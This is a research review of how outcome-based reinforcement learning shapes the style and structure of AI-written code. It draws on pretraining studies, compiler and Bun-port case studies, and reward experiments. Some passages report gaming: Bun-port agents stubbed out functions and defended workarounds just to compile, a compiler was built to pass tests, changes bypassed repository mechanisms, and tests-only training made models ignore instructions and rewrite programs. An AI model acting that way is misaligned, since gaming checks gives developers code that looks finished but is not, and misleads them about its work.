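The most direct evidence on what happens to a model's inherited habits comes from Zhao and colleagues. Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, so it is hard to tell which habits came from it. Zhao and colleagues therefore pretrained their own models from scratch, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on open collections of mathematical text. They mixed in up to three sets of worked problems, each with a recognisable format. In TinyGSM, each solution is a Python function that always has the same name and repeats the question in its docstring. In OpenMathInstruct1,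 the code sits between special tags, and in OpenMathInstruct2, the solutions are written in ordinary language.

The team then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and rewarded only correct final answers. A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's Python format in its first pass over the training problems, and its accuracy rose most at the same time. Models pretrained on the other mixtures also ended up with one dominant format. As the selection argument predicts, the trained models still imitated their pretraining data, but much less of it.

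The model usually settled on the format in which it was most accurate at the start, but not always. In one run, 62% of the model's answers were initially in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, and it switched to TinyGSM's. Doubling the OpenMathInstruct1 data in pretraining left the starting shares about the same, but that model settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format. It did so even though its TinyGSM answers were more accurate, and its overall accuracy fell. The ideal formula predicts either a lasting mixture of formats or a shift to the more accurate one, so it can't explain this run.

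The larger models tended to prefer ordinary language. In one case, this happened even though ordinary language was the rarest format at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better at reaching correct answers in ordinary language, while a smaller one relies on simple code. The worked example doesn't capture this kind of change because it treats the reward for each style as fixed. During training, a model improves more at some styles than at others, so a style with room for improvement may become dominant despite a poor start.

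A stronger KL penalty preserved some variety. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.001, the 150-million-parameter model still used mostly TinyGSM's format but kept some answers in ordinary language, and it reached a similar accuracy. Removing the penalty gave about the same result as setting it to 0.001, as one would expect if 0.001 is already very weak. Under GRPO, however, the model converged on TinyGSM's format even with the stronger penalty.

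Zhao and colleagues pretrained a small model on TinyGSM alone and tracked how its coding style changed during PPO. It settled on one kind of quotation mark where it had used two, and it increasingly copied the question into the docstring, even though the reward covered only the answer and a docstring takes extra tokens. The docstring result counts against the idea that training erodes every readable feature that earns no reward. However, the reward did not penalize extra tokens, and copying the question may have helped such a small model get the answer right.

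Zhao and colleagues trained models far smaller than today's coding systems, on arithmetic rather than software. They found that outcome-based training can preserve and even exaggerate an inherited style, but can also shift a model from the most common style in its training data to another style in the same data.

### Can training reach new kinds of program?

The selection argument also depends on exploration, since training can reinforce only what the model writes. In the worked example, compressed code has a prior of 2%, so a group of eight attempts has about a 15% chance of containing it, and it will appear many times over many groups. One of the longer runs by Yue and colleagues used 128 problems per step and eight attempts per problem for 450 steps, or about 461,000 attempts in all. A form that appears on average once in a million attempts would have only about a 37% chance of appearing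 even once in that run.

Yue and colleagues explain why reinforcement learning may not do for language models what it did for Go. There are vastly more possible texts than possible moves, so a model that started from random text would almost never earn a reward. The pretrained prior makes learning possible by steering the model towards sensible attempts, but it also keeps the model near them, because most departures produce nonsense and fail.

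They tested this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. With one attempt each, models that had been through outcome-based training beat the models they started from. With dozens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. One mathematics run made the model much more reliable without expanding the range of problems it could solve. On the run's training problems, success at the first attempt rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell from 67.2% to 64.3%.

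The same pattern appeared in code. Yue and colleagues tested DeepCoder-14B and Code-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that its developers had trained on 12,000 programming problems. For about fifty consecutive problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest tasks, they published a list of the ones solved. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23, and Code-R1 solved 19 of those and one other. Pass@k is more trustworthy for code than for mathematics, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, while a wrong mathematical argument can end in the right number.

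These results concern which problems a model can solve, and two models can solve the same problem with very different code. Yue and colleagues came closer to testing form by measuring how likely the starting model was to write the trained model's answers. They found that those answers were very likely, more so than many of the starting model's own. The same result for code would strongly support the selection argument, but the test used only two competition mathematics problems.

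The evidence is also mixed on whether a KL penalty preserves variety. Yue and colleagues found that a penalty with β = 0.001 left first-attempt accuracy about the same but sharply reduced the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. In the main PPO comparison by Zhao and colleagues, a higher penalty kept the share solved within 64 attempts stable.

### Tasks the starting model could not solve

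By contrast, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report in *ProRL* that training for much longer can uncover strategies that the base model can't find even with extensive sampling. Sun and colleagues, who later ran their own tests of the question, say the evidence came from puzzles on which the base model did poorly. *BroRL* (2025), a follow-up, argues for increasing the attempts per problem as well as the number of training steps. Under the selection argument, more attempts give rare programs more chances to appear.

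Longer training can also weaken the original prior's influence. According to a summary by the blogger Ted Zhao (2025), ProRL limits the KL divergence but periodically replaces the reference model with a newer one. If each stage ran to its ideal limit, the formula would multiply the weights by exp(r/β) again at every stage, so three stages at a β of 0.1 would have the same result as one stage at 0.033. In case (c), compressed code would rise from 10% to about 63%, even though β would still be 0.1 at each stage.

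*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test with programs. Its benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build a factory that accepts or rejects robots according to the colours on the tape each one carries. Sun and colleagues invented a small programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining.

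The researchers chose a group of puzzles in which the factory must accept any tape that contains a given run of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass-or-fail reward didn't help, because every attempt failed. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test passed, but the model still produced almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward after the partial-credit training, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps, then improved abruptly and eventually solved essentially all the puzzles.

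This is an exception to the claim that training can't take a model beyond what it could already do. The model succeeded after first practising on a related group of pattern-matching puzzles, but not after practising on number-comparison puzzles of similar difficulty. On a harder group, in which the factory must add colours to the front of the tape, the model found no complete solutions even when training gave partial credit.

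The programs were less novel than the jump in score suggests. Sun and colleagues print attempts at the same puzzle from before and after training. The puzzle asks the factory to find one blue followed by three reds. Both attempts use a finite-state machine, a standard technique in which the program remembers how much of the pattern it has matched so far. The attempt from before training rejects the tape at the first mismatch, so it misses a pattern that starts later. The trained model carries out the same familiar plan correctly. After a mismatch, its program goes back to an earlier state and keeps looking, as a textbook solution would.

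The untrained version sends bad tapes to an explicit rejection state. The trained version, which is the one that works, has no such state and loops forever when the tape runs out without a match. The rules of the puzzle count an endless loop as a rejection, so the program is correct, though in most software a programmer would treat such a loop as a serious fault. One pair of programs can't show that training caused the loop, but it illustrates how a conventional algorithm can include an unconventional detail when the tests accept it.

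Another part of DELTA tests whether models can write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving shapes. After training on basic versions of separate skills, such as moving containers and gravity, the model could combine some of them in new tasks, and its success rate rose from near zero to 60–70%. The rate stayed near zero on tasks that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising a perfectly repeating path. Sun and colleagues conclude that code lends itself to combining known parts, but that inventing a new approach remains difficult. The dispute has continued into 2026 with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose title is a direct reply to Yue and colleagues.

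### Familiar parts and an unfamiliar whole

DELTA's partial credit points to a general weakness in the exploration argument. A model can learn to write a strange program through a series of small changes. Suppose a program involves ten small choices, such as whether to shorten a name or leave out a comment, and the model takes the terse option 20% of the time at each. If the choices are independent, it will take all ten terse options about once in ten million attempts, so the fully compressed program would almost never appear in training. But each terse option would appear often. If each one saves tokens and the reward penalizes token use, training can strengthen them separately. Once each reaches 80%, the fully compressed program appears in more than one attempt in ten.

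Programmers use one-letter names, skip comments and pack expressions onto one line, but they seldom do all three throughout a project, so selecting among human habits can still produce code that hardly any human would write. The same could happen with defensive code, where each check is ordinary but the number of checks is unusual. Sampling limits a model much more when a new program needs an idea that none of its attempts contains even in part, as the failures on DELTA's harder tasks suggest. Pretraining therefore protects better against unfamiliar algorithms than against gradual changes in style.

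Fine-tuning on other models' output may already have made the prior less human. Yue and colleagues found that such training can give a model new abilities. DeepCoder-14B's developers, for example, started from a model that had already learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning. The code in the *Echo Chamber* experiments also came from other models, since GPT-3.5 wrote the solutions in TinyGSM. Keeping a model close to its reference model preserves whatever style the reference model has, including any it picked up from another model.

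## The case that languages, codebases and reviewers keep code conventional

Pretraining explains where a model starts, but its code also has to compile, work with other code and be something people can later change. The argument is that code that became too strange would fail one of these requirements. How far that restrains training depends on whether the failure affects the reward. Code that doesn't compile fails its tests and lowers the reward immediately, but code that a colleague would dislike doesn't lower the reward unless the developer has made the colleague's opinion part of training.

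### Compilers and interfaces

A compiler translates source code into instructions a machine can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Many compilers include a type checker, which rejects errors such as passing text to a function that needs a number. These rules exclude gibberish and also syntax carried over from other languages. *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (2026) tested models on Cangjie, a new language for the HarmonyOS operating system. More than four fifths of the failed programs contained foreign syntax that the Cangjie compiler rejects.

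Compilers mostly don't constrain surface style. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025) studied code without its indentation, spaces and line breaks, and in many languages such code is still valid. Compilers also can't check whether a variable's name suits it. They have more influence on program structure, especially in Rust, whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and normally rejects code that might use the memory after its release. A Rust programmer therefore has to arrange the data so that ownership is clear, but the choice of algorithm is still largely open.

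A library's interface is the set of function names, inputs and results that other code relies on. If twenty files call `first_repeat` with a list, a model that rewrites the function must keep its name and accept a list. Interfaces therefore keep names and structure conventional at the edge of a module. They don't constrain the code inside it, and both versions of `first_repeat` have the same interface. Good design weakens the constraint, because programmers hide a module's workings so that they can change them without having to change other code. A parser of 5,000 lines may have only one function that the rest of the program calls.

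### Existing code and its reviewers

An existing codebase can influence the style, structure and algorithm of new code together, mainly by example. A language model continues the text it is given, so it is more likely to write short functions and descriptive names when the existing files are full of them. That may be why one report describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as better behaved in existing codebases. Tests do little to enforce these conventions, though. In the Kwai team's runs, some changes passed the tests while bypassing the repository's own mechanisms.

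Reviewers can enforce standards that tests don't check. In many projects, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer can refuse it for poor names, a needless new class or an algorithm that nobody on the team can follow, even if every test passes. This requires someone to read the code, which StrongDM forbids.

Developers can also bring reviewers' preferences into training. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (May 2025), the company used reinforcement learning on real-world coding tasks to train codex-1, a version of its o3 model, to write code that "closely mirrors human style and PR [pull request] preferences" and to keep running tests until they passed. Alexander Embiricos of OpenAI told VentureBeat that the company had trained the model to infer a project's style from its code, because style "matters as much as correctness" (*OpenAI launches research preview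 of Codex AI software engineering agent for developers*). Cursor later rewarded coding style in training Composer 2, which suggests that the practice isn't limited to OpenAI.

In the invented date-reading example, compressed code earned 0.15 more reward than idiomatic code because it used fewer tokens. A style reward of 0.15 for idiomatic code would cancel that advantage, and in the ideal limit the two styles would return to their original ratio of 30 to 1, however weak the KL penalty.

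In its statement, OpenAI described an aim rather than a measured result, and didn't specify whether the preference worked through a separate score, the choice of tasks or something else. The statement only partly supports the sceptics. It is a good reason to expect commercial models to write acceptable code, but OpenAI would have had less reason to train for style if rewarding test results had been enough to produce such code.

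### The agent as a later reader

Even if no person ever reads the code, an agent starting a new session still has to. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a project in which 16 copies of Claude wrote a C compiler together. Each session started in a fresh container with no context, and an agent could spend a long time finding its way around, so Carlini told the agents to keep extensive README files and progress notes. The agents also often rewrote functions that already existed, so he gave one agent the job of merging duplicates.

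Carlini's agents took in 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, or about 14 in for each one out. Much of that input was probably the same material supplied again at successive steps, so the ratio overstates how much new code they read. Still, if a clear layout saved each of the project's nearly 2,000 sessions 1,000 tokens of searching, the total saving would be about 2 million tokens. Comments add tokens to every session that opens the file containing them.

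Some of what helps people navigate code also helps agents. In *A Language For Agents* (2026), Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, argues that agents work best when they can understand a piece of code without loading the rest. He notes that they usually have only a few files open and find the others with text search. They struggle when one thing has several names, when macros (code that generates other code) hide what runs, or when they have to look elsewhere to work out a value's type. His evidence is his own experience rather than a controlled test, but it gives a plausible reason to use distinctive names and clear modules even if no human reads the code.

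The same pressure could favour code that only models find convenient. Indentation shows people the shape of a program, but a model receives a single sequence of tokens. Earlier studies disagree about whether formatting helps it. A model could also explain Huntley's Haskell function despite its one-letter names. Other features might become more common than people like. Ronacher would accept longer code if it left less ambiguity, for example by stating types that programmers now omit to save keystrokes. So code written for agents might be wordier than human code.

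In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma (2026) tested six agents on four esoteric languages, including Brainfuck, in which every command is a single punctuation mark. The strongest agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck, then debugged the Python. This gave them a readable version to work on, even though the required output was close to unreadable. Familiarity may explain this choice as well as readability does, since models have seen far more Python than Brainfuck.

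Whether training rewards this kind of legibility depends on how long an attempt lasts. Within one long attempt, muddled code can keep the model from earning the reward. But in the usual set-up the attempt ends when the task does, so the reward is the same even if the code makes later features harder to add. A developer could change that by setting a series of tasks on the same growing codebase and rewarding success on the later ones.

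### A compiler written from scratch

Carlini's compiler is a useful test because it had no existing codebase to copy. He asked for a C compiler, written in Rust, that was compatible with GCC (a long-established free compiler) and could build the Linux kernel. Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 100,000 lines over two weeks, for just under $20,000. The compiler built a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families, compiled large projects such as the SQLite database, and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

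The programs Claude's compiler produced ran less efficiently than GCC's did with all optimisations off. Linux allows 32 kilobytes of code for one early stage of booting on x86 processors. Claude's version took over 60, so the compiler called GCC for that stage. Carlini judged the compiler's Rust code reasonable but nowhere near an expert's.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler framework, reviewed the compiler's source code. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the design "LLVM-like". He found LLVM concepts in it such as GetElementPtr, an instruction that calculates where an item sits within a larger block of data, and Mem2Reg, a step that moves variables out of memory into faster storage. He saw "nothing novel" in the implementation and compares it to a competent textbook version that a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project.

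Compatibility with GCC can't explain this resemblance, because it determines which programs the compiler must accept and how its output must behave, but not whether it has a step called Mem2Reg. Carlini's instructions explain some of it, since he asked for an SSA intermediate representation (a standard internal form in which each variable receives a value only once) and had one agent criticise the design as a Rust developer would. Most of the resemblance probably comes from pretraining. Lattner infers that LLVM and GCC were in the training data and that Claude effectively translated large parts of them. The compiler is therefore better evidence for the influence of pretraining than of surroundings.

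This case also partly answers the objection that new projects have no conventions to follow. According to Lattner, the first major commit (a saved set of changes) laid out the basic architecture, so later sessions already had a codebase to fit. The same process could also preserve a strange first design, and Lattner warns that AI amplifies bad structure as well as good. Compilers are also an unusually favourable case for conventional code, because courses and open-source projects have documented their standard design for decades, which is not true of a company's internal billing system.

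Lattner also thought several of the compiler's design choices looked like attempts to pass tests, where a person would have built something more general. He expected it to do poorly on programs outside its test suite. His criticisms suggest that a conventional architecture can still contain parts that fit the tests too closely.

### A port of half a million lines

When Claude rewrote Bun in Rust, it had a large human codebase to follow. Bun is a popular program for running and building JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in a language called Zig before he used language models. He now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to convert 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the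 model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Sumner asked for Rust that looked like a mechanical translation of the Zig, so that his team could still maintain the code. The Zig source therefore determined most of the result. He first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide matching Zig patterns to Rust ones. Agents then translated the 1,448 files, and two other agents reviewed each piece of work. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so the same suite could check both versions.

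Sumner shows one function in both languages. The Rust version makes the same checks in the same order and repeats the explanatory comments word for word. Its name and capitalisation follow Rust custom, and a few types differ. Rust had more influence on the program as a whole. To speed up compilation, Sumner split one unit into about 100, which meant untangling circular dependencies. That left around 16,000 compiler errors for the agents to fix.

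Compiler errors alone were a poor guide. When Sumner asked the agents to make everything compile, they began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to defend workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. His instruction applied a human preference to the code without requiring a person to read every line. Sumner did read a lot of the code beside the original, but the final change added about a million lines.

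The finished code follows the conventions of the old Bun more closely than those of Rust. About 4% of it is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where Rust relaxes some of its checks. Some of these blocks are unavoidable because Bun uses libraries written in C and C++, but Sumner expects the share to fall as his team makes the code more idiomatic. Copying the original's form also caused bugs. Most of the 19 known regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a check in the Zig code also updated a list of files. Release builds leave out the equivalent Rust check, so they did not update the list.

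The port shows that an existing codebase can determine the form of a very large program when a developer insists on it, but not what Claude would have written without the Zig code. A more informative experiment would give the same model only Bun's documentation and tests, then compare its design with Sumner's.

### Languages designed for agents

If agents write most code, people may redesign programming languages for them, and code could then fit its language without being familiar to people. *AI Coders Are Among Us* (2024) proposed a grammar for Python that uses fewer tokens but is harder for people to read. More ambitious projects followed in 2026. InfoQ's *Vercel Labs Ships Zero* (2026) describes Zero, a language from the web company Vercel that is designed on the assumption that AI agents will be the main readers of its compiler's messages. In *Vercel Labs Builds a Programming Language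 Designed for AI Agents* (2026), Vercel's technology chief reports that a rewrite of Bun in Zero passed 98.7% of tests within about 22 hours, but nobody had independently verified the result.

Among these languages, NanoLang, which Willison (2026) tried out in January, is designed to be readable for people as well as easy for models. Vera goes furthest in the other direction by removing variable names. Allan (2026) argues in *Vera* that models often choose misleading names or lose track of what a name refers to. In Vera, `@Int.0` means the most recently introduced whole number and `@Int.1` the one before it. Every function must also declare what it requires of its inputs and what it guarantees about its result, so the compiler can check both.

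Allan's first example suggests what people lose without variable names. A function called `safe_divide` takes two whole numbers and returns `@Int.0 / @Int.1`. If the numbers are passed in the order written, `@Int.0` is the second, so `safe_divide(10, 2)` would divide 2 by 10. The stated guarantee repeats the same formula, so the compiler would still verify the function. Names such as `numerator` and `denominator` would have made the unusual order obvious. Ronacher's advice also conflicts with removing names, since he wants names that agents can search for.

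Allan's *VeraBench* (2026) tested how well six models write Vera. Each model got 50 problems, with the language's manual in the prompt because no model had seen Vera in training.

| Model | Python | TypeScript | Vera | Vera minus Python (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 86% | 91% | 100% | +14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 88% | 79% | 83% | −5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 96% | 88% | −8 |
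| GPT-4o | 93% | 83% | 78% | −15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 88% | 79% | −17 |

Allan's headline result is Kimi K2.5's perfect score in Vera. He also describes the three flagship models (Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4) as essentially level in Vera and Python, with an average of 93% in each. That parity depends on Kimi K2.5, as the other five models all did better in Python. Across all six, the averages are 86.5% for Vera and 92.5% for Python. Each model had one run, and Claude Sonnet 4's TypeScript score changed from 79% to 88% between two versions of the benchmark. The models are also well behind the current frontier. Their ability to write a new language from its manual is impressive, but the results don't show that removing names helps, because Vera differs from Python in many other ways.

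Models can need more tokens to write in a less familiar language, even an established one. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five models the same 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, which has much less public code than Python. Most models were about as accurate in OCaml as in Python, but they used 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens. Some agents wrote a Python prototype first. Penalizing token use during training would therefore discourage a model from choosing an unfamiliar language, although a developer could reduce the extra token use by training the model on that language.

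Ronacher expects new languages to succeed anyway, partly because an agent can now rewrite a missing library instead of waiting for people to build one. If he is right, comparison with human code will become harder to define, because people have written a lot of Python but almost no Vera.

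## What experiments show when the reward is changed

The clearest way to test how outcome-based training affects code is to train the same model on the same tasks with different rewards and compare the results. Several groups have run experiments close to this, mostly with small open models and mostly on bug fixing. Bug fixing is convenient because the task starts from an existing program, so researchers can measure how much of it the model changes.

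### Rewarding fixes that look human

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, compared a reward based on tests alone with one that added a learned judgement of whether a fix looks human. Their examples came from RunBugRun, a collection of programming-contest submissions. Each example had a problem statement, a buggy Python program, unit tests and a human-written fix. The team used 22,000 examples for training and 500, from different problems, for testing. Every run started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the team prompted the model to correct the code without rewriting everything from scratch.

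In the tests-only runs, a fix earned 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed. The other runs added a discriminator, a second copy of the starting model that outputs a probability, D, that a person wrote a given fix. The two models train together:

1. The model in training writes eight fixes for a buggy program, and the harness tests them.
2. The discriminator reads the problem, the buggy program and each fix, but not the reasoning that came before the fix, and outputs D.
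3. A fix that passes earns D, and a fix that fails earns nothing.
4. GRPO uses these rewards to update the first model.
5. The discriminator trains on human fixes and passing model fixes, so that it keeps up as the model's habits change.

Suppose people rewrite the whole program in 5% of their fixes and the model does so in 90%. An ideal discriminator would then give a rewrite a D of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.90), or about 0.05, and a local fix a D of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 0.90. A working local fix would therefore receive about 17 times as much reward as a working rewrite. This gap would shrink as the model wrote more local fixes. Once the model rewrote programs as rarely as people do, D would be 0.5 for both and the reward would no longer favor local fixes, whereas a fixed bonus for small edits would still favor them.

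Training with both tests and the discriminator raised the share of bugs fixed from 50% to 65%, about the same as training with tests alone. The tests-only model learned to write programs from scratch, despite the instruction in the prompt, while the model trained with both made edits that closely matched the human fixes in size. Damani and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the human fixes, and training on the discriminator's output without any tests. Both methods produced small edits but improved accuracy little, so the model needed the tests to learn to fix bugs and the human examples to learn to fix them locally.

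The bug-fixing runs had no KL penalty, so nothing in the reward kept the tests-only model close to its starting point. A penalty might have reduced the rewriting, but the team tested one only on other tasks, including story writing. There, the strongest penalty kept the stories closer to human ones, though not as close as the discriminator did.

Damani and colleagues describe their reward as putting correctness first, which is true of any single attempt because a failing fix earns nothing. Over many attempts, though, a style that passes less often can still earn a higher average reward. If local fixes passed 40% of the time and rewrites 80%, the values of D above would give local fixes an average reward of 0.36 and rewrites 0.04. Accuracy didn't fall in this experiment, but the formula doesn't rule that out.

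### Small edits and human-looking code

The edit distance in this study is the number of tokens inserted or deleted between the buggy program and the fix. Because the comparison is with the buggy program, not the human fix, a low number means that most of the original author's code survived. Reviewers care about this. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026), three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working fixes, each pair for the same bug. When a majority agreed on which fix was easier to review, it was the smaller edit, by a similar measure, 94.8% of the time.

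Edit distance does not tell us whether the new code looks human. Suppose someone deletes the line `seen.add(value)` from the plain version of `first_repeat`, so that the function never finds a repeat. The ordinary fix puts the line back. Another fix changes the condition instead:

```python
        if value in seen or seen.add(value):
            return value
```

This version works, using the same trick as the packed one, and adds about as many tokens as the ordinary fix. It scores very well on edit distance, though few programmers would write it.

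A large edit can also produce ordinary code. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a function that should round a number to the nearest whole number, with halves going away from zero. The programmer had confused rounding up with rounding down in two places. A model that Ke and colleagues had trained on correctness alone replaced the function with ten lines that use Python's `math.floor` and `math.ceil`. The new version is shorter than the original, and many programmers would write something like it, but it is still wrong because it rounds −14.5 to −14 instead of −15.

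Damani and colleagues' result is good evidence that rewarding a model only for passing tests can make it disregard the code it was given, which matters for program structure in real projects. It is weak evidence that the replacement code is unlike human code, because the team reported only accuracy and edit size for bug fixing. The discriminator evaluated whole programs, so it may also have discouraged other features that human code lacks.

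### The same model before and after

Ke and colleagues come closest to the comparison this question needs because they measured the same models before and after tests-only training. They used the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on Python and on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. For training data, they had the model put bugs into correct programs, producing 10,242 buggy Python programs and 11,200 buggy Verilog ones. They tested the models on 164 Python functions and 352 Verilog programs.

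A fix counted as minimal if it passed every test and changed no more lines than the reference fix. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of fixes that worked on the first attempt, followed by the percentage that were also minimal.

| Model and language | Before training | Tests only | Tests and edit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 53.8 / 33.7 | 80.5 / 34.3 | 79.1 / 68.0 |
| 7B, Python | 86.3 / 60.7 | 89.8 / 47.4 | 91.2 / 81.6 |
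| 3B, Verilog | 45.9 / 34.1 | 47.9 / 18.6 | 52.6 / 37.4 |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4 / 36.7 | 68.4 / 8.5 | 68.7 / 68.1 |

In all four rows, tests-only training raised the number of working fixes and lowered the proportion of them that were minimal. The larger model on Verilog changed most, with the minimal share of its working fixes falling from about 64% to about 12%. The trained model's success on harder tasks can't explain this drop, because the number of minimal fixes also fell. The model must have started rewriting programs that it used to repair with a small change.

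Ke and colleagues think the model makes large changes to reach a correct program without locating the bug. This is plausible for short programs with a clear description, since a model that can solve the problem from scratch doesn't need to understand the mistake. If rewriting passes the tests even slightly more often than repairing, the reward favours rewriting, just as it favoured extra checks in the invented date-reading example. The effect also extended beyond the training tasks. After tests-only training on Python, a model's rate of minimal fixes in Verilog fell from 36.4% to 10.9%, and its rate of working fixes fell from 57.1% to 48.8%.

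The last column of the table shows results with an added penalty for large edits. The penalty applies only to fixes that pass, and only when enough of the attempts in the group pass. In the Python runs with the larger model, a working fix could lose at most 0.05 out of a reward of 1. Even so, the penalty raised minimal fixes from 47.4% to 81.6%.

GRPO magnifies small differences in reward when every attempt in a group passes, which is why the Cursor team altered it. This magnification probably explains why such a small style reward was enough to change the code. It should also apply to reward differences that nobody intended to affect style, such as a small penalty for each token used.

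Zhu and colleagues found a similar contrast between rewards in a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They inserted between one and ten small bugs into each of 4,141 working programs for training, and tested the trained models on types of bug that were not in the training set. Their reward was

reward = 0.1 − e if the fix passes, and −0.2 if it fails

where e is the edit beyond what the known fix requires, as a fraction of the program's length. A working fix with an e above 0.3 therefore earns less than a broken one. After training on correctness alone, the model fixed 73.5% of the bugs with an average e of 0.189. With the full reward it fixed 78.2%, and the average e was 0.050. The correctness-only fixes also added more than three times as much cognitive complexity, a score based on branches and nesting, so they differed in program structure as well as in length.

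This experiment has two limitations. It compares rewards with each other, so it doesn't show that training on correctness made the edits larger than they were at the start. The team also created every bug by making small changes to a correct program, so undoing those changes is always a correct fix and the smallest one. When the reward favored small edits and ignored the tests, 77.5% of the fixes still worked. In a real project, the correct fix is sometimes a large one.

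### Rewarding measured quality

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, tried to reward good code in general. They combined existing checkers such as Pylint and Mypy with checks of their own to look for problems including unused code, missing docstrings, overly broad exception handlers, insecure calls and slow loops. Each problem adds a weight to a total, W, from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical fault. The quality score is

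quality = 1/(1 + W)

and the full reward is

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × tests passed + 0.5 × quality

where all three parts run from 0 to 1. Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models with this reward on 200 Python problems written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, because they found the standard sets of problems too simple to bring out differences in quality. They also trained a control version of each model without the quality part.

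| Model | Quality: control | Quality: with reward | Tests passed: control | Tests passed: with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

Rewarding a score is expected to raise it, so human judgments were a more informative test. Expert annotators saw pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which, and chose the one of higher quality. They preferred the model trained with the quality reward in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. This is good evidence that the score measured something programmers value, at least for Qwen.

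The evidence is weaker for Robeyns and Aitchison's claim that correctness did not suffer. It held for Qwen and Llama, but OLMo's share of passed tests fell by more than a quarter. The weights in the reward may explain this. A program that fails every test but has no detected problems scores 0.70 (0.2 for format and 0.5 for quality). A program that passes every test but has one problem of medium severity, which has a weight of 2.5, scores about 0.64. For a weak model, tidying up code may be an easier way to gain reward than passing tests.

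In one example of how a code-quality reward changes defensive code, the task was to add up the values at certain positions in a list. The control model put each lookup inside an error handler for positions beyond the end of the list, although its own loop had already excluded them. The model trained with the quality reward left out the handler and an unused import, and added type annotations. But it also added a redundant check that returns 0 for an empty list, which the rest of the function would do anyway.

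Code can also be high quality in this sense without resembling human code. People often leave out docstrings and type annotations, and the notebooks that Grotov and colleagues studied were full of things a checker would flag. A model with a perfect score might write code that reviewers like but that few people would bother to write.

### Rewarding closeness to the human patch

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) rewarded resemblance to human work directly and used no tests in the training reward. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was given the description of a bug from GitHub and the full contents of the relevant files, and it wrote a patch. If the format was wrong, the reward was −1. Otherwise it was the textual similarity, from 0 to 1, between the model's patch and the one that the project's developers had accepted. Training ran for 1,600 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems.

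This taught the model to fix bugs. On SWE-bench Verified (500 real GitHub issues), the trained model solved 34.8% in a single attempt when given the right files, compared with 29.6% for a fine-tuned version of the same model. The untrained model solved only 5.4%, mainly because it seldom got the format right. It reached 16.6% with 20 attempts and a vote among the valid ones. The headline result of 41.0% came from generating 500 patches for each issue and using tests, only after training, to help choose one.

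Similarity to one patch is a crude measure of a good fix. Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding only exact matches, and the average reward stayed near zero throughout because there are so many ways to write a real patch. *BoostAPR* (2026), which describes a later method for training models to repair programs, reports that 41% of the method's successful fixes on SWE-bench had a token overlap with the reference patch below one half. A similarity reward would give all of these correct fixes lower scores. It would also give a high score to a copy of the human patch with `<` in place of `<=`, which might not work at all.

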